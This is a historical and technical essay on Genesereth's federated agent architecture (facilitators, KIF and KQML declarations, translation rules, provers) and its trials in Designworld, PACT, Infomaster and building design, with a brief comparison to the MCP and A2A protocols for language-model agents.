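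Some of these rules are easy to check from the record. A seller that quoted $5 to one buyer and $6 to another within the period has broken its commitment, and nobody needs to examine its program to establish this, so companies could keep their code secret. Other rules require evidence from outside the conversation. One of Singh's examples is that the buyer's cheque must not bounce, which only a bank can confirm. His 1998 proposal outlined a research programme, and he acknowledged that the fundamental problems of agent communication were far from solved.

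Later researchers took up the idea. *G2CP* (2026) describes work by Yolum and Singh on protocols that use commitments to handle exceptions, and work by Fornara and Colombetti on how commitments arise and end. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) repeats the objection that semantics based on beliefs does not suit independently built agents, because their internal representations are hidden.

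This criticism applies more to Labrou and Finin's semantics and to FIPA ACL than to Genesereth's account. His test of agenthood does not mention beliefs or intentions, and the truth of a KIF sentence does not depend on what its sender believes. His requirement that an agent do its best is the closest he comes to a hidden condition.

Singh's other demand conflicts with Genesereth's design. Singh held that an agent should be able to refuse a request, unlike an object, which always carries out the methods that other programs invoke. By this standard, Genesereth's software agents are closer to objects. Whether that matters depends on who owns the agents. A laboratory that runs all the programs in a design system has little reason to let one refuse another's request, but a company would be unwise to connect its database to a system that required it to answer every competitor's questions for free.

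### Agents that want payment

Genesereth acknowledges this limitation near the end of his 1997 chapter, explaining that he has assumed agents share enough common interest to help one another without direct reward. He expected that as the internet became more commercial, agents would work for their creators' profit, charging for services and negotiating to maximise their expected utility, perhaps measured in electronic currency. He was examining ways to add some of these abilities to the federated system.

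Charging would change the replies agents are allowed to give, and it would also give agents reasons to misstate their abilities, which the facilitator relies on them to describe. An agent that earns money from each request has a reason to exaggerate its abilities, while one that wants to avoid unprofitable work has a reason to understate them. In setting out agents' duties, Genesereth assumes that neither problem arises.

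A decade earlier, in 1985, he and his doctoral student Jeffrey Rosenschein had published a formal model in which agents with different goals could communicate and make binding promises. A standard example from game theory shows why promises matter. Suppose two agents each choose whether to help the other. If both help, each gains 3, and if neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. Each agent gains more by not helping, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so without an agreement both end up with 1. If each can make a binding promise to help on condition that the other does, both can get 3.

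The following year, Genesereth, Rosenschein and Matthew Ginsberg, who later attacked KIF, analysed what rational agents could do without communicating. So when Genesereth designed software agents that had to cooperate, he knew that programs might have reasons not to. Binding promises also resemble Singh's commitments, because both need some way to make an agent keep its word. According to Genesereth, KQML could carry a promise, but the duties he set for software agents include no procedure for enforcing one.

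### Protocols for language-model agents

Developers now face similar choices with agents built on large language models. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, connects such agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in 2025, connects them to one another. Both use JSON-RPC, a standard format for requests between programs. An MCP server lists the data, tools and prompt templates it offers, while an A2A agent publishes an "agent card" with its abilities and address. A2A also specifies the stages of a long task, which an agent can complete, reject or pause to ask for more information, so it allows the refusals that Genesereth denied to software agents. Predoaia and colleagues built the same team of agents with each protocol. With MCP, they had to write their own code to track conversations and tasks. A2A provided more of this but was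 much more complex to implement.

Neither protocol has an equivalent of ACL's formal vocabulary. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a language model interprets the descriptions of what an agent or tool can do, and that neither protocol has built-in provisions for trust, pricing or accountability. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a correctly formatted request to book a flight to New York. The protocol does not check whether the two agents agree on what "book_flight" requires or what "New York" refers to. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared the specifications of 18 protocols and found little or no support in MCP for clarifying requests, maintaining shared context or verifying interpretations. They rated A2A much higher, with explicit support for clarification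 and context and partial support for verification, but they point out that it does not determine whether two agents interpret a request the same way. An agent can pause a task to ask a question, but only if it notices that the request is ambiguous. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains that natural language can express more nuance and spares developers the work of designing ontologies, while formal messages are easier for machines to verify.

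## How facilitators used agents' declarations, and how the system did in trials

In Genesereth's design, which he calls a federated system, an agent sends its description to the facilitator on its own machine and normally exchanges messages only with that facilitator. Facilitators pass messages between machines. An agent can send a message without an address, and the facilitator must then find a recipient. An A2A agent, by contrast, publishes its card so that other agents can contact it directly.

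He wanted at least one facilitator on every machine, since two programs on the same machine would otherwise have to communicate through another machine. He saw little reason to have more than one per machine, because a single facilitator can do anything that two can.

### Declaring abilities and needs

Once connected, an agent sends its facilitator two kinds of declaration. A `handles` declaration describes requests the agent can answer, and an `interested` declaration describes messages it wants to receive. One of Genesereth's examples is a business agent that can list a company's dealers:

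`(handles business-agent '(ask-all ,?variables (dealer ,?dealer ,?vendor)))`

The quoted part is a pattern for KQML messages, and the commas mark the parts that can vary. If another agent requests all of NEC's dealers, the facilitator matches the request to this pattern, sends it to the business agent and returns the answer without identifying the program that supplied it.

Declarations can also have conditions:

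`(<= (interested cs-manager '(tell (released ,?manufacturer PC ,?model))) (member ?manufacturer '(ibm toshiba nec micro-international)))`

The arrow `<=` denotes an implication with the conclusion written first. The agent `cs-manager` has declared an interest in new PC-compatible computers from only four manufacturers. When another agent announces Micro-International's model 6500D, the facilitator finds the manufacturer on the list and forwards the announcement.

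Sometimes a facilitator needs a third agent's help to check a condition. In one example, a computer systems manager at a publishing company wants to hear about new PC-compatible laptops. A product agent announces the Micro-International 3600D, but the announcement doesn't include what kind of computer it is, and the facilitator doesn't have that information either. So the facilitator sends two questions to the product agent, which has declared that it can answer them. Once it learns that the 3600D is both a PC and a laptop, it alerts the manager.

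### Converting an old program

Few existing programs could send such declarations, so Genesereth describes three ways to convert these programs. The first is to write a transducer, a separate program that translates between the old program and the facilitator. The transducer's author needs to know only what messages the old program accepts and produces, so this method suits programs whose code is unavailable or too delicate to change. In the publishing example, a transducer converts ACL into commands for the product agent's SQL database and converts the results back into ACL.

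A wrapper is code added to the old program itself. It can read and change the program's data directly, which is faster than exchanging messages with a transducer. It also works even if the program had no way to communicate with other programs. The sales manager's calendar program joins the system this way.

The most drastic method is to rewrite the program. This may be necessary in engineering, where many programs report no results until they finish. A program that reports partial results can get early feedback from other programs and avoid spending time on an unworkable design. ACL can express partial results, but neither a transducer nor a wrapper can extract them from a program that does not make them available.

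### One chip, several messages

A facilitator's simplest service is routing messages by content. Suppose three programs have declared their interests to it: a layout program in the positions of objects, a domain editor in what kind of thing each object is, and a board editor in rows and columns. The facilitator receives the message `(tell '(member chip1 chips))`, which means that chip 1 is a chip. It gives its reasoning program the query `(interested ?a '(tell (member chip1 chips)))` to find an agent `?a` that is interested in this message. Only the domain editor's declaration matches, so the facilitator forwards the message there.

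Often no declaration matches a message as it stands. The table shows what the facilitator does in three such cases, all involving a chip in row 10, column 16.

| Service | Incoming content | What the recipient wants | What the facilitator sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | `(= (pos chip1) (point 10 16))` | `position` sentences | `(position chip1 10 16)` |
| Splitting | `(= (pos chip1) (point 10 16))` | Separate rows and columns | `(= (row chip1) 10)` and `(= (col chip1) 16)` |
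| Buffering | `(= (row chip1) 10)`, and later `(= (col chip1) 16)` | `pos` sentences | `(= (pos chip1) (point 10 16))` |

For the translation, the facilitator needs a sentence relating the two notations:

`(<=> (= (pos ?x) (point ?row ?col)) (position ?x ?row ?col))`

The operator `<=>` means "if and only if". The facilitator derives the new sentence from this sentence and the incoming one, and finds that the layout program has declared an interest in it. Both notations keep the row and column separate, so the translation requires no arithmetic. The Macintosh program's single number, 1,048,586, would be harder to translate because the facilitator would have to calculate the row and column from it.

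Some recipients also restrict the logical form of the sentences they accept. A relational database, for instance, may accept only simple facts. To tell it that chips 1 and 2 are soldered, a facilitator would have to send two separate facts instead of one sentence joining them with `and`.

A facilitator can also split a question. If an agent asks whether a chip is at a certain position, the facilitator can ask the board editor about the row, then about the column, and combine the answers. *The Federation of Collaborative Design Agents* (Khedro and Teicholz, 1997), which applies Genesereth's design to building engineering, gives an example that needs two agents. A contractor's program asks for the price of a ton of steel in Deutsche Marks. One agent gives the price as $200, and another gives the exchange rate as $0.65 to the mark. The facilitator divides 200 by 0.65 and replies with a price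 of 307.69 marks.

In the buffering example, the facilitator stores the row until the column arrives. It would soon run out of space if it stored everything, so Genesereth has it store a fact only if no agent already stores facts of that kind and the fact could help produce a message that some agent wants.

Before any messages arrive, the facilitator analyses the declarations and translation rules to find which lines of reasoning could lead to something an agent needs. It ignores the others, because deriving every possible conclusion from each message would be impractical.

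### Direct links

Sending everything through a facilitator can be wasteful. Genesereth describes a database and an editing program on the same machine. Every time a user changes an entry, the editor must format a message, the facilitator must route and translate it, and the database must decode it. If no other agent needs these changes, the facilitator can give each program the other's address so that they can communicate directly.

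The facilitator can later tell the two programs to end or modify their link, for instance if a third program declares an interest in the same changes. It therefore has to act when agents join, leave or change their declarations, but not whenever a user edits an entry.

KQML also lets an agent ask for a more direct exchange. According to *Facilitators and Mediators*, an account of how KQML supports different arrangements of agents, an agent can use a `recommend` message to ask the facilitator for the name of a suitable agent, then contact that agent itself. With `recruit`, the facilitator finds an agent to handle the request, and that agent replies directly to the original sender.

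### A prover that might never stop

The facilitator's reasoning program works backwards from a question, much as Prolog does. Genesereth illustrates this with a rule that *r* holds between *x* and *z* if, for some *y*, *p* holds between *x* and *y* and *q* holds between *y* and *z*. To find out whether *r* holds between *a* and *c*, the program looks for a suitable *y*. It first finds that *p* holds between *a* and *a*, but it can't prove that *q* holds between *a* and *c*. It goes back and finds that *p* holds between *a* and *b*. Since *q* holds between *b* and *c*, the answer is yes.

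Unlike Prolog, the program accepts all of first-order logic, including "or" in a conclusion. It also tries short proofs before longer ones, so one endless line of reasoning can't prevent it from finding a proof elsewhere. When a conclusion does not follow, the program may search forever, a limitation that comes with core KIF. Genesereth thought this would not happen often but considered it a real danger in system software.

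He therefore added a preprocessor, which admits a sentence to the facilitator's database only if it can prove that the sentence will not cause an endless search. He describes three tests:

- **No functions.** The rule `(<= (p ?x) (p (f ?x)))` shows the danger. To prove `(p a)`, the program tries to prove `(p (f a))`, then `(p (f (f a)))`, and so on without end.
- **No recursion.** If no relation depends on itself, even indirectly, the chain of questions must end.
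- **Recursion only on smaller parts.** A rule may reduce a question about a list to questions about its items, because a finite list eventually runs out of parts.

Genesereth justifies the first test by pointing out that a database without functions in effect reduces to propositional logic, for which a decision procedure exists. So some procedure is sure to finish, but a backward search like the one he describes may not. For example, the rule that *x* is above *z* if *x* is above *y* and *y* is above *z* has no functions, but a backward search can keep replacing one question about "above" with two more. The facilitator would need to use the decision procedure or some other safeguard against such repetition.

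The preprocessor also rejects some harmless sentences. No program can determine in every case whether a set of sentences will cause an endless search, so this one rejects whatever it can't prove safe. For example, a rule might check the rows of a board by adding 1 to the row number each time and stopping at row 20. It would fail all three tests because it uses a function (addition), it uses recursion, and the number grows instead of shrinking, even though the search would end after at most 20 steps. Genesereth thought the tests took little computation and would accept most of the declarations programmers needed, but he gives no figures for how many sentences they reject.

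### Designworld, PACT and Infomaster

Genesereth first tried the approach in Designworld, a system for making prototypes of small electronic circuits. An engineer entered a design at a workstation, and a robotic cell built the circuit from standard parts. The system could also diagnose and repair the finished product. It consisted of 18 agents, each a separate process, running on six machines. Any agent could move to another suitable machine or be replaced by an equivalent program, and if one was removed, the others kept working.

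The Designworld programmers hardly communicated until the very end, and then only about vocabulary. They did not have to rewrite any programs afterwards, because the facilitator handled the remaining disagreements. This is close to what Genesereth wanted, but he considered the experiment "somewhat suspect" because a single team had written all the software. Members of one team may make similar assumptions without discussing them.

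The Palo Alto Collaborative Testbed (PACT) was a harder test, with tools that several teams had built separately. *PACT* (Cutkosky, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993) describes it as a joint experiment by research groups at Stanford, Lockheed, Hewlett-Packard and Enterprise Integration Technologies. It connected four existing systems, including Designworld, and eventually ran 30 processes on 18 machines. Each system modelled a different aspect of a small robotic arm, such as its dynamics or its electronics. Together they simulated the whole arm and passed on the effects of a design change, in what Cutkosky and colleagues call a simple redesign scenario.

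PACT showed that separately built engineering tools could cooperate on one device. It provides less evidence about networks of facilitators because, according to *Facilitators and Mediators*, all its agents used one central facilitator. The same account predicts that a national network would require new techniques.

Infomaster brought the technology to the public, first as a search for rental housing in the San Francisco Bay Area. Every morning, an agent collected classified advertisements from several newspapers' websites, converted them into a structured format and loaded them into a KIF knowledge base. Genesereth reports that Infomaster handled 3,000 queries on the first day it was available to new Stanford students, an average of about two a minute. This shows that people would use the service and that it could handle a modest load, but it is weaker evidence of interoperation, because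 the advertisements were already in one knowledge base when the queries arrived.

Stanford planned a more demanding test on campus, a two-year project estimated to cost $600,000, in which Infomaster would combine academic and administrative databases. The Stanford University News Service (1996) gives the example of a student database that lists each student's adviser and a faculty database that lists each professor's name and advisees. Infomaster can combine them only if someone has specified that the "adviser" in the first is the "name" in the second. Whoever added a database would have to define its terms in this way. Dennis Rayer, a project manager, said one open question was how much work it would take to add and maintain databases.

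Genesereth does not compare any of the three systems with a rival method, such as CORBA or hand-written translators. The trials therefore do not show whether his approach saved labour overall, once the work of writing declarations and translation rules is included.

### Five hundred rules for a cabin

Later trials in building design give a better idea of that work. Genesereth had supervised Khedro's doctoral thesis, so these were not independent tests, but Khedro and Teicholz report difficulties as well as successes.

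Their first system, CIFE WORLD, linked eight programs for designing buildings and planning their construction. The researchers connected four programs to one facilitator, then added the other four and a second facilitator. The programs needed no further changes to work with two facilitators. If a structural designer moved a steel frame by five feet, the facilitators notified the programs for drawings, foundations and costs, but not the construction planner, because the move left the connections between the parts unchanged.

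Their third and last project was much harder. It connected systems from Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Illinois and a US Army laboratory to design a simple cabin. The four systems described buildings so differently that the researchers wrote over 500 translation rules. Some were trivial, such as one relating "Story" to "Storey". Others had to combine several objects. One system described a beam's location and its physical characteristics in separate objects, while another used a single object for both, so the facilitator had to hold the first object until the second arrived, as in Genesereth's example of the row and column.

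To write these rules, the researchers often had to ask the other teams what their terms meant. Genesereth had wanted to spare programmers this kind of negotiation. Khedro and Teicholz called the project an extreme case and thought a shared vocabulary for the parts the systems had in common would have reduced the work. Even so, the project involved only four systems and one cabin, a small start for a method meant to connect any program with any other.

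They also found that the consistency of shared information was "at risk", because several designers could change a design at once. Their second system, AgentCAD, partly solved this by giving each object an owner. Only the owner could change or remove the object, though the owner could transfer ownership to another designer.

Cranefield and Purvis (1996) describe a related difficulty in *An Agent-based Architecture for Software Tool Coordination*. They wanted agents to carry out tasks that require several programs in the right order, such as marking students' assignments and then updating a database. They concluded that the Stanford facilitator did not support such planning well because KIF has no notion of state or time, so they added a separate planning agent. Every other agent tells the planning agent which actions it can perform, what must be true before each action and what will be true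 afterwards.

A user can write times or states into KIF sentences, as Cranefield and Purvis do in their declarations. But the facilitator's stored sentence `(= (row chip1) 10)` includes no time. If the chip moves before the facilitator receives its column, the facilitator could combine an old row with a new column and report a position the chip never occupied.

### Limits and remedies

Genesereth acknowledged that his facilitators were slower in the worst case than systems that only match patterns. He thought this was often acceptable when programs could not otherwise work together, but not when they had to control machines in real time. His remedies were to control the search better and to use software that generated fast routing programs and translators for particular pairs of agents.

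A large system would need many overlapping vocabularies, or ontologies, which Genesereth proposed to organise in a network. A specialised ontology would inherit words from more general ones and replace any definitions that did not suit it. Since each request would refer to one ontology, the facilitator could ignore facts that belonged only to unrelated ones.

He also suggested restricting which sentences a facilitator accepts. If it accepts only simple facts without variables, reasoning becomes a database lookup, and the time this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of facts. A binary search takes about 10 steps for a thousand facts and 20 for a million. But such a facilitator could not use conditional declarations or translation rules, which were the main advantages of Genesereth's design over CORBA. A milder restriction that rules out only recursive definitions would keep many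 of these advantages and still allow limits on reasoning time.

Facilitators run continuously, so the number of stored facts could also grow without limit. Genesereth would let each facilitator's maintainer decide what to record and discard some facts when space ran out. A facilitator might then lose a row before its column arrived.

Connecting every facilitator to every other would also be inefficient, since a thousand facilitators would need 499,500 links. A tree-shaped network would need only 999, but the failure of one facilitator could cut it into separate parts. Genesereth preferred a network with some spare links, in which facilitators record where messages have been to keep messages from circulating forever.

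To save space, each facilitator would send its neighbours a summary of what its agents can do. If one agent knows about Apple's dealers and another about IBM's, the facilitator might declare that it can answer questions about the dealers of all personal computers. A question about NEC's dealers could then reach agents that cannot answer it. Shorter summaries lead to more of these wasted requests.

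Genesereth had partial solutions to the problems of security, crash recovery and inconsistent declarations, but he thought they needed further work. He also doesn't describe any way for a facilitator to check that a declaration is true. If an agent falsely declared that it could quote steel prices, the facilitator would send it contractors' requests and pass on whatever prices it returned.
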